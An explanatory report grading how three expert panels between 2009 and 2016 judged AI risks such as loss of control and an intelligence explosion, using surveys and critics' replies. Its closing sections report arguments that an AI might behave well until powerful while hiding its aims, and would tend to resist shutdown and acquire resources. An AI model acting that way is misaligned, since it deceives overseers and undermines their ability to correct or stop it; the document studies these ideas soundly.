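# Which AI risks expert panels called speculative between 2009 and 2016, and how those judgements held up

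## The three reports and how to grade their calls

Between 2009 and 2016, groups of researchers and officials in the United States published three reports on what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to society. Each group had to decide which dangers deserved immediate work and which were too remote or too poorly understood to act on. All three took misuse seriously, meaning harm that people cause deliberately with AI. They gave much less weight to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They gave even less to the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines able to design better machines would improve at an accelerating rate.

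The panels usually described such dangers as "speculative", meaning that they thought there was too little evidence of the possible harm to guide present action. This differs from judging a harm improbable, though the panels sometimes confused the two. This report uses "call" to mean a panel's stated judgement that a risk was likely, unlikely, urgent or not worth acting on yet.

The first report came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest major scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the members to consider whether machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to public worries about losing control of them. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme for a public briefing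 in July 2009, puts the number of participants at twenty-five. The chairs wanted a report that both scientists and the public could read. They set no horizon (the period a forecast covers), and the closest the report comes to one is a remark about innovations "over the next several decades".

In August 2009 the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), which noted that the panel had not yet issued its final report. A month earlier, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) had said a report was due later that year. AAAI's page on the panel still lists only the chairs' report, the slides from the briefing and the newspaper article. The public record of what twenty-five people concluded is therefore mostly a short summary by two of them, and a phrase like "overall skeptical" doesn't show how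 many disagreed.

The second report came from a programme that Horvitz also proposed. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) argued that many of the 2009 questions were too large for a single meeting and suggested convening a new panel every five years for at least a century. Stanford University agreed to host the programme, known as AI100. Its standing committee recruited a panel of seventeen experts, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the panel's report, was published on 1 September 2016 for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers. The committee had asked the panel to consider possible advances over fifteen years and their effects on a typical North American city, so the report covers the years to 2030 and excludes military uses of AI.

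The third report, dated 12 October 2016, is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. Federal staff, rather than an outside panel, wrote it after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. Most of its recommendations are for federal agencies. Its main dated forecast is that machines were "very unlikely" to show broad intelligence equal to or greater than a person's within twenty years, by 2036. A companion report on jobs, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed that December.

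Agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate opinions would be. Nine of the twenty-four people on AI100's panel and standing committee had sat on the 2009 panel, and the White House staff endorsed what they described as the consensus of private-sector experts. Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the AI100 report also helped shape the White House's workshops and the resulting reports. The five workshops the council lists had finished by 7 July, eight weeks before AI100 published its report, so any influence on them must have come through people or drafts.

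### What AI could do in 2009 and in 2016

In 2009 machines could barely see or hear. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that researchers had developed techniques for reasoning, search and planning by assuming that something else would "somehow" supply the perception. He said that Stanley, the best-known self-driving car of 2005, drove "blind". The New York Times illustrated its article on the panel with a robot that could open doors and find a socket to recharge itself. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a voice system that asked patients about their symptoms. Its on-screen face answered "Oh no, sorry to hear that" when a mother reported that her child had diarrhoea.

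Horvitz and Selman themselves contrasted AI with biology. They had chosen the Asilomar conference centre in California partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, when discoveries were coming very fast and there had recently been a moratorium on experiments. AI faced no such emergency. The chairs wrote that its progress had been "relatively graceful", and researchers openly called the pace "somewhat disappointing" compared with earlier hopes. The chairs did see companies and others putting AI into use faster than before. Selman later summed up the mood as a belief that the field needed careful study, with "no high urgency for immediate action", which was reasonable given the evidence available in 2009.

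Seven years later the evidence was quite different, mainly because of deep learning, in which developers train many-layered networks of simple connected units on large amounts of data. The White House staff reported that the best AI system's error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. In early 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a human champion at the board game Go in a five-game match. Its developers first trained it on records of expert play, then had it improve by playing large numbers of games against itself. AI100 reported that Google was receiving a fifth of its mobile searches by voice and that its self-driving cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles.

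Few had expected this. Selman noted that the core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but that they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. He also listed what was still missing, including common sense about language. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that "it" means the table. Selman considered it an important unknown whether machines could reach that level of understanding.

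The 2016 systems were also narrow. AlphaGo played Go, and image classifiers labelled images, sometimes badly. White House staff noted that a classifier could identify an object with high confidence in what people see as random noise. Research on systems that could hold a real conversation was only beginning. The AI100 panel therefore had good grounds for calling the AI of its time specialised.

### Language models, general-purpose models and agents

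Much of the evidence for judging the panels comes from language models, a later kind of AI system that developers train to predict text. They show the model a passage, compare its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjust the model so that its next prediction is a little better. Usually they then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

A general-purpose model is a single trained system that can do many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each one. For example, the same large language model can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This differs from what the White House staff called "General AI", a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental work. A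 general-purpose model doesn't have to meet that standard, and may do some tasks worse than a child would.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents work with little or no human oversight, and gives creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples of what they do. Many current agents are language models connected to software that carries out their commands and returns the results. Researchers in 2016 used the word "agent" more loosely, for almost any program that chose actions, including AlphaGo.

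### Four questions for each call

AI100's standing committee hoped that later readers would find its first report useful "for both its failures and successes" in predicting the course of AI. People can be right for bad reasons or wrong for good ones, so grading each call takes four questions rather than a single mark.

1. Did the outcome match the call within its horizon?
2. Was the premise true? A premise is a factual belief about AI on which a call rested, and it can fail even when the call holds.
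3. Was the advice useful whatever the outcome? The 2009 panel doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, yet it saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave. Such research is worth having whether or not the doubt was sound.
4. Was the wording precise enough to test? "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace", from AI100, fixes neither "soon" nor "commonplace". The White House forecast about human-level intelligence has a date, which is better, but "very unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

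AI100's most sweeping call shows that a correct call can also be an easy one. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". That was correct as a statement about 2016, and nothing in the next few years contradicted it. But even someone who held the fear Horvitz had recorded in 2014, that people "could one day lose control of AI systems", could have agreed with all of it.

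The panel's call held, but one of the beliefs behind it is now out of date. In the same summary, the panel described each application of AI as needing years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". The panel did not offer this as a formal argument for safety, but it supports the reassurance, because a machine built to do one job is hard to imagine as a threat to everyone. The description was fair in 2016, but by 2026 it no longer fit the leading systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, deals entirely with general-purpose systems. Anyone who repeats the reassurance now needs a new reason for it.

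The panel recommended more funding for research on the security, privacy and social effects of AI, which would have been sensible under almost any outcome. It also warned that meeting AI mainly with fear would slow development or drive it underground, and so impede work on safety. How good that warning was depends on how large the dangers were, which is still disputed. The panel's wording holds up worst, because it gave no dates for "imminent" or for "the near future", its phrase for when machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely to appear. The call can already be graded correct if "imminent" means within a few years, but not until 2030 if it covers the whole period to then.

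### Hindsight and forecasts that are still open

Anyone who grades old forecasts already knows some of the outcomes, which distorts the grading. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) defines hindsight bias as the tendency to give an outcome a higher probability after learning that it happened than one would have given it beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff introduced ways to measure the bias in 1975, using stories from history. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate that work. One succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants in its first study, and two failed, one of them in 2025. Salmen and colleagues did find the bias with a different design. They also found that people lowered their estimates when told, after learning an outcome, to judge as if they did not know it, so it helps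 to think back to what was known at the time.

The main danger in grading the AI panels is hindsight, because the success of deep learning now looks inevitable. Selman, one of the 2009 chairs, admitted in slides within about five years that the field had not predicted it. The surprises continued after 2016. According to the announcement of a November 2026 talk on the third AI100 report, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the talk will look at the 2021 panel's predictions and at why insiders underestimated how far developers could get by enlarging the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If specialists could miss that in 2021, when large language models already existed, it is harsh to blame the 2016 panel for missing it. It would be fairer to criticize a panel for ignoring evidence it had or for stating a guess as a finding.

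As of December 2026, the forecasts for 2030 have four years left to run, so they can be graded now only if events have already settled them. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 may already have come true, but it cannot be marked wrong until the period ends, even if the technology looks far behind schedule. One clear counterexample can disprove a forecast that something will not happen at any time, but confirming it requires waiting until the end of its period. The White House forecast about human-level intelligence is of this second kind, so it cannot be marked correct before October 2036. The 2009 panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion have no end date, so they can never be fully confirmed.

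## How the panels sorted risks

Much of the sorting happened before the panels weighed any evidence. The organisers chose the members, wrote the questions, divided the work and limited the subject, and each choice affected how much attention a risk got.

### The 2009 panel and its three groups

AI100's standing committee later described the 2009 panel as AI experts joined by scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. Most of the 25 people listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* were technical researchers, such as Andrew Ng, who worked on machine learning, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, was one of the few exceptions. The list did not include Vernor Vinge or Ray Kurzweil, the two writers who had done most to popularise the "singularity", a predicted point at which machine intelligence would transform the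 world.

AAAI asked Horvitz and Selman's panel to consider the "nature and timing" of future successes in AI, whether researchers needed guidelines, and whether policies should restrict what autonomous systems do. It also asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of long-term anxieties. AAAI introduced the worry about control by mentioning Good, whom it called a statistician, and Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. Alongside them it discussed popular films and Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in laws.

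AAAI divided the work among three groups, but their names changed as the study went on.

| Original title and chair | Title in the August 2009 report | Description in the 2014 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines (David McAllester) | Pace, Concerns, Control | "more speculative long-term outcomes" |
| Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing (Milind Tambe) | Shorter-Term Challenges | opportunities and concerns "arising in the near term" |
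| Ethical and Legal Challenges (David Waltz) | Ethical and Legal Issues | legal and ethical challenges |

In July 2009, IJCAI's programme for the public briefing still listed the second group's subject as disruptive advances. A month later the chairs presented its work as "Shorter-Term Challenges" and did not explain the change. Perhaps the members had found more to say about the near term. But the new title affected how the report reads. A group studying which disruptive advances might come, and when, could have treated long-term risk as a problem in technical forecasting. Under the new title, it covered privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and malicious software. That left the long term to the first group, whose subject the chairs described as concerns "expressed by lay people". The word "speculative" came five years later, in Horvitz's memo proposing AI100.

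Lack of evidence can't fully explain how the panel sorted the risks. Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used AI for malevolent purposes, but they still recommended research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Nobody had reported a large-scale loss of control either, yet the panel advised telling the public how unlikely it was. The most likely reason for the difference is that malware already existed, so the members could easily imagine malware that learned, but they saw no comparable path from the systems of 2009 to ones that people could not stop.

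The panel talked by email and phone for several months before it met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's photograph of the attendees names 19 of the 25. Stone, who later led AI100's panel, and Barbara Grosz, who later led its standing committee, are not among those named, so they may have taken part only remotely. The two chairs then wrote up the results in phrases such as "shared sense" and "some panelists", and gave no votes or counts. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) still had "interim" in its title when a publisher reprinted it three years later in a book about the singularity.

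In their summary, the first group also suggested that AI researchers explain to outsiders the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". The group wanted to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Whether a problem is actionable is a reasonable test for a small panel with little time, but it favours problems for which researchers already have methods. A serious problem can fail the test because nobody has started work on a method for it.

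Horvitz left the question more open in his 2014 memo. He listed eighteen topics for AI100, including criminal uses, warfare, and threats to democracy from automated persuasion. Loss of control was a separate topic, under which he asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. He wrote that studies might show the fears were baseless or show how to make the feared outcomes less likely. He also expected that delays in using beneficial AI would continue to do more damage than the harms that worried some people. The memo proposed topics for a century of studies, however, and the first panel could cover only a few of them.

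### AI100's first panel

AI100's standing committee expected to have several years to plan its first study. Grosz and Stone recall that within a few months of the launch in December 2014, public interest in AI had grown so much that the committee had to shorten the schedule. It wrote the charge in the summer of 2015, and the panel started work that autumn.

Thirteen of the seventeen members worked at universities. The other four came from Microsoft Research, the Allen Institute for AI, the robot maker Rethink Robotics and X, a research company that began inside Google. Fourteen were based in the United States, and the others in Canada, India and Israel. Unlike the 2009 panel, this one had several members from outside computer science, including the legal scholar Ryan Calo and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Grosz and Stone concede that, because of the haste, the members' countries and fields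 were less varied than they had wanted, and some readers of the report complained about this.

Five of the seventeen panelists had also sat on the 2009 panel: Stone, Tambe, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus and David Parkes. Four of the seven members of the standing committee had too: Grosz, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell. The overlap on the committee probably had more influence, because the committee wrote the charge, which set the questions the panel answered. There are innocent reasons for the overlap, since Horvitz founded AI100 as a successor to the 2009 study and naturally turned to people who knew it.

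AI100's committee considered a survey of AI's subfields, a study of a single technology and a study of one application area. It chose city life in 2030 because many technologies would be used together there, then narrowed this to North American cities because a short study could not cover the rest of the world adequately. It left out military uses because of this focus. The committee added that it did not mean to play down their importance, and mentioned "potentially destabilizing developments". We therefore cannot infer from the omission how dangerous the members thought AI weapons were.

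Within these limits, the panel chose eight parts of city life where AI seemed most likely to have an effect in the next fifteen years, including transport, healthcare and policing. For each, it looked fifteen years back and fifteen years ahead. This approach suits risks tied to a particular place or trade, such as unfair policing software or job losses among drivers. Loss of control belongs to none of the eight areas, so it had no chapter, and the panel's best-known remarks on it are in the summary and overview at the front. Horvitz had listed both warfare and loss of control, but the 2015 charge excluded warfare by focusing on cities and gave the panel no particular reason to investigate loss of control.

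The panel filtered opinions as well as topics. According to Grosz and Stone, the members "deliberately did not give much weight" to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, although the popular press was full of them. They wanted a sober assessment by people at the centre of the technology. Grosz and Stone do not explain how the panel decided that a position was excessive. If members judged this by their own expectations, the rule more or less guaranteed that the report would be close to those expectations.

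The panel's members brainstormed online and drafted sections during a full day of writing at AAAI's conference in February 2016. After several rounds of revision, they met in July to choose the main messages, which they printed in the margins. (Grosz and Stone date this meeting to 2017, which must be a slip, because the report came out in September 2016.) The panel's members thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", so the committees evidently had some disagreements. The executive summary lists everyone on both committees and records no dissent.

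### What other researchers thought

There is little evidence about wider opinion in 2009. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results of a vote at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, which many prominent researchers attended. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 thought machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought it would take more than fifty years. The 2009 panel's scepticism was ordinary by the standard of that vote.

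Three surveys give a better picture of 2012 to 2016. Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, questioned participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the field's 100 most cited living authors. Etzioni, who served on both the 2009 and 2016 panels, had AAAI poll its Fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives his question and the results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015.

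| Survey | Invited | Replied | When advanced AI might arrive | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 549 | 170 (31%) | even chance by 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| The 100 most cited authors within that survey | 100 | 29 (29%) | even chance by 2050 | 8% (mean) |
| Etzioni's poll, March 2016, from AI Impacts | 193 | 80 (41%) | 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, 25% never | no question |
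| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | even chance within 45 years | 5% (median) |

The rows are not directly comparable. Müller and Bostrom defined advanced AI as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The last column also mixes means with medians, and a few very worried respondents can raise a mean much more than a median.

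Critics have objected most to Müller and Bostrom's sample. Walsh (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017) pointed out that only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were likely to expect general AI soon. In Walsh's own survey in early 2017, the median date for an even chance of general AI was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Readers of a news website gave a median of 2039, almost exactly Müller and Bostrom's figure. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI group was also more pessimistic about the outcome, giving "extremely bad" a mean probability of 24 percent, against 8 percent among the most cited authors.

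Some sceptics refused to answer. The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether they expected advanced AI later than the respondents did, but only three answered, which is too few to tell.

Etzioni drew a much stronger conclusion from his poll than his question allowed. He published the results on 20 September 2016, less than three weeks after the AI100 report, in an article headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He grouped the Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" with those who chose "never" and described both as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

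The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", even though he was among the best-known people warning about the risk. Müller and Bostrom had asked about outcomes, and more than half of the highly cited authors who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also argued that ignoring a possible catastrophe just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away would mean ignoring climate change too.

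Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the narrow question of what Etzioni's poll showed. Their objection also applies to the panels, because "not soon" and "not a danger" are separate judgements, and the word "speculative" makes them easy to confuse. Etzioni replied in November that the scientists agreed on the need for data and that "time will tell". He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

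Grace and colleagues come closest to testing the panels' judgements, because they asked about importance and urgency separately. They showed respondents part of an argument by Russell that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Russell and Dafoe write elsewhere that the risk comes from releasing a process that pursues its objectives more intelligently than the people who specified them. Seventy percent of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 11 percent thought the problem was not real. But 63 percent rated working on it now as less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 percent rated it as more valuable. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 percent thought it was probably right.

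The panels' priorities therefore matched those of most researchers in 2016, who also wanted to work on other things first. But the panels sounded less worried than the field was. A 5 percent chance fits the 2009 phrase "low likelihood", but few people would feel "overall comfort" about a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, the survey's own example. In addition, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, while 12 percent wanted less.

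These answers are not very reliable. A third of the respondents had thought only a little, or very little, about when such AI would arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast for a 50% chance moved from 45 years away to 122, although the two questions are logically similar. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field on average than non-respondents, so they were probably junior to the panel members, but neither factor predicted the dates they gave.

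Who counts as an expert remains disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers a later and larger survey in the same series. In it, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that the organisers had again left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

### Scientists and futurists

The 2009 chairs wrote that the "panel of experts" was sceptical of radical views "expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". In 2016 AI100 contrasted its findings with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press, and said the frightening portrayals in films and novels were fictional. Both groups said who held these worries as well as what they thought was wrong with them.

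Sociologists call this kind of writing boundary-work, a term from Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else, but Gieryn studied how scientists make this distinction in practice when they address the public. They credit science with selected qualities that make some other activity look unscientific by comparison. Doing so may help them gain authority and funding, deny these to rivals, or protect their research from political interference.

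One of Gieryn's cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Another case is early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where phrenologists claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The city's anatomists argued that only trained experts could judge such claims, while the phrenologist George Combe told audiences to check them for themselves. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get a university chair. The Edinburgh School of Arts also refused to let phrenologists use its lecture halls.

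The AI reports fit Gieryn's account in several ways. The panels wrote for the public and had interests at stake. Horvitz worried in 2014 that anxiety about machines taking control might slow or shut down valuable research, and AI100's panel warned in its margins that badly informed regulation "would be a tragic mistake". The source of the warnings also mattered to the 2009 panel. Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that members found them too alarmist.

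The clearest sign is that the Horvitz and Selman report does not name Good, a statistician whom AAAI had named in its charge as a source of the idea of an intelligence explosion. The report describes the idea, but the only writers it names in its discussion of long-term outcomes are Kurzweil and Asimov. A reader who knew nothing else would think popular authors had invented the worry.

People inside the field had raised this risk for decades. Dafoe and Russell's list of those who had pointed to it includes Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it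 substantial. By 2012 or 2013, Selman, one of the 2009 chairs, had become less comfortable. In a signed comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, from Müller and Bostrom's survey, he called recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning". Russell wrote in the same document that the field needed to "grow up".

Bloggers made the same distinction more crudely. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced fears about AI and that none of them was an AI researcher. It then gave the views of "actual AI researchers", starting with Etzioni. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of researchers who were worried. It included only professors at good universities with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies. Both sides treated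 AI researchers as the people whose opinions should count, though they disagreed about the danger.

In other respects the panels don't fit the pattern. Some members of the 2009 panel wanted more work to define an intelligence explosion and find out how likely it was, whereas Edinburgh's anatomists did not propose research into phrenology. Horvitz acknowledged in 2014 that scientists had raised the possibility of losing control. Gieryn warned against treating boundary-work as fictions that serve scientists' interests. Tyndall's two descriptions of science, for example, both had some truth, and he chose whichever suited the occasion.

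Another, simpler explanation is that the press was exaggerating and the experts were correcting it. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, an article about Etzioni's poll, opened by asking readers whether they would "live long enough to be enslaved" by AI, and said that Bostrom had often made headlines by predicting that they might. But Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe, Russell and Etzioni disagreed about almost everything else, but all three thought the media had misrepresented the subject. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton went further in his reply to Müller and Bostrom, attributing the fear of AI largely to "sales of books and films".

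The public expected human-level machines sooner than researchers did. In Walsh's survey, the date by which website readers saw an even chance of such machines was more than two decades earlier than the AI experts' date. The gap doesn't show who was right, but it explains why the experts felt a need to calm people down. They also had a professional reason to do so. Funding had dried up in past AI "winters" because results fell short of public expectations, and Walsh wanted to avoid another.

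Both explanations are probably true. A correction aimed at newspapers and films was justified, and it would have served the field's interests even if nobody on the panels had intended that. But it answered only the weakest version of the worry. AI100 told readers that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon, which did not address the arguments of Good and Russell. The panels could have made the same correction and added that some respected colleagues were worried for other reasons. The 2009 report attributes the worry to the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists, and AI100's executive summary mentions only the popular press.

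## Why loss of control was set aside

The 2009 panel wanted outsiders to hear "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" about the long-term dangers of AI. The report by its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, contains very little of that rationale. It records that members were sceptical and that progress had been slow, but hardly connects the two. The two 2016 reports give more reasons, though none of the three reports sets out the whole argument, so readers have to assemble it themselves.

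### The argument in five premises

1. The warnings came from outside the field. The 2009 chairs described the worry about intelligent machines as "fueled by popular novels and movies".
2. Progress was slow and gradual. AI100's panel wrote that AI technologies get better "in a continual, incremental way".
3. AI systems were specialised. The same panel called them "highly tailored to particular tasks".
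4. No machine had lasting goals of its own. AI100's panel reported that nobody had developed one with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and thought this unlikely to change soon.
5. Alarm could itself do harm. AI100's panel warned that fear would lead to missteps that "slow AI's development or drive it underground".

Loss of control seemed distant because progress was slow, AI systems were specialised, and they had no lasting goals. The warnings also came from outside the field, which was a reason to trust them less, and acting on a mistaken warning could do harm by causing alarm.

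The panels' best argument for setting aside loss of control was that AI systems were specialised. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that each problem in "narrow" AI had seemed to need its own methods, so developers could not just extend one solution to everything else. Attempts to do so had made "little headway over many decades". The record at the time supported this argument, but its premise no longer fits the leading systems of 2026.

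The evidence about the pace of AI progress was mixed. White House staff recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, and that it took forty years. But they also wrote that progress since about 2010 had "surprised AI experts". AI100's panel described progress as incremental in one place and as "patchy and unpredictable" in another. If experts could not predict past progress, they had little basis for expecting future progress to be gradual.

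The remaining arguments were mostly assertion. AI100's summary fairly observed that no machine had lasting goals, but it gives no reason to expect this to continue, and today's agents have made the forecast harder to judge. The summary also gives no example of a technology that fear drove underground. People inside the field had raised the worry as well as outsiders, and who raised it is weak evidence of whether it was justified.

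AAAI sent the White House a more careful version of this judgement in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, published extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). AAAI wrote that most AI researchers doubted superintelligence and that successes such as AlphaGo had misled the public. But it also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, arguing that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of other autonomous systems. It asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. AAAI was therefore treating control as a present engineering problem, while rejecting the superintelligence scenario that had drawn attention to it.

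### The critics' replies

Most critics did not claim that dangerous AI was close. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) agreed in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), that a "robot rebellion" belonged in science fiction. They worried that a very capable AI might be indifferent to people and have other uses for the scarce resources, such as energy, that people need to survive. Such a system might also behave well only until it was powerful, because people who discovered its aims too early could destroy it. Good behaviour by early systems would then be weak evidence of safety.

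Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so they could not be confident that it would arrive within a few decades. But they also could not rule out unforeseen advances, and they pointed to better hardware and "enormous datasets" that earlier researchers had lacked. That part has held up. Their suspicion that AI was "primarily a software problem" that needed new insight has held up less well, because deep learning soon succeeded with old ideas and far more computing power.

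Two short responses accompanied the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's report. In one, the computer scientist Itamar Arel thought the report reflected "disappointment and frustration" that no breakthrough had come. Without a breakthrough, he argued, people inevitably think of AI as the narrow systems they already have. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the "not so distant future", and mentioned deep learning, then a niche field, as an example of what brain research could inspire. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would be able to influence its course. Dismissing the possibility, he wrote, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

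The other response came from Vinge, who mostly listed points of agreement, though his writing on the singularity made him a likely critic. He agreed that AI research was only part of a much larger effort, since demand for better computing and automation came from almost every direction. He also thought the most important way to get a good outcome was through better tools for collaboration, along with continued discussion. Unlike climate change, he wrote, the singularity would attract more and more people "mostly for happy reasons". Vinge still wrote as if the singularity were on its way, so his agreement did not extend to the panel's doubts. If he was right about demand, the slow pace of AI research in 2009 was a poor guide to what would follow.

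In 2013 Stuart Russell took the question directly to AI researchers, chairing a session called "What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in Beijing. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, recalls in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that Russell wanted the field to organise itself as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. The hall was full, although the session was on a Friday afternoon and Bryson had half expected people to be out seeing the city.

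Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made a fuller case for safety research in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016, first published in 2015). They argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of building broadly human-level AI negligible. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. They wrote that a "non-negligible" chance of success in AI is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

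Many past forecasts were too cautious, like Rutherford's, and many were too bold, like Simon's, so we can't estimate the odds from a few famous examples. The insurance comparison is also imperfect, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. But it supports taking a small precaution under uncertainty, which was all Russell and colleagues asked for.

They also had an answer to the premise about lasting goals, based on work by Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. An AI system that selects whatever actions best complete its task would tend to avoid being switched off or given new instructions, because either would stop it from completing the task. It would also tend to acquire resources, which are useful for almost any task. The system would need no goals beyond its task to behave this way. The argument assumes that it understands enough about the world to recognise shutdown as an obstacle,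 which was a large assumption in 2015. Russell and colleagues called systems without this tendency "corrigible", and thought researchers could already make progress on designing them.

By 2016 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was offering the White House four "shovel ready" research topics:

- how to keep learning systems behaving as intended when feedback becomes rare
- how to stop them resisting interruption
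- how to prevent destructive solutions that satisfy an objective too literally
- how to work out what people want without asking them directly

The 2009 panel had favoured "actionable" problems. These topics suggest that at least parts of the control problem had become actionable within seven years.

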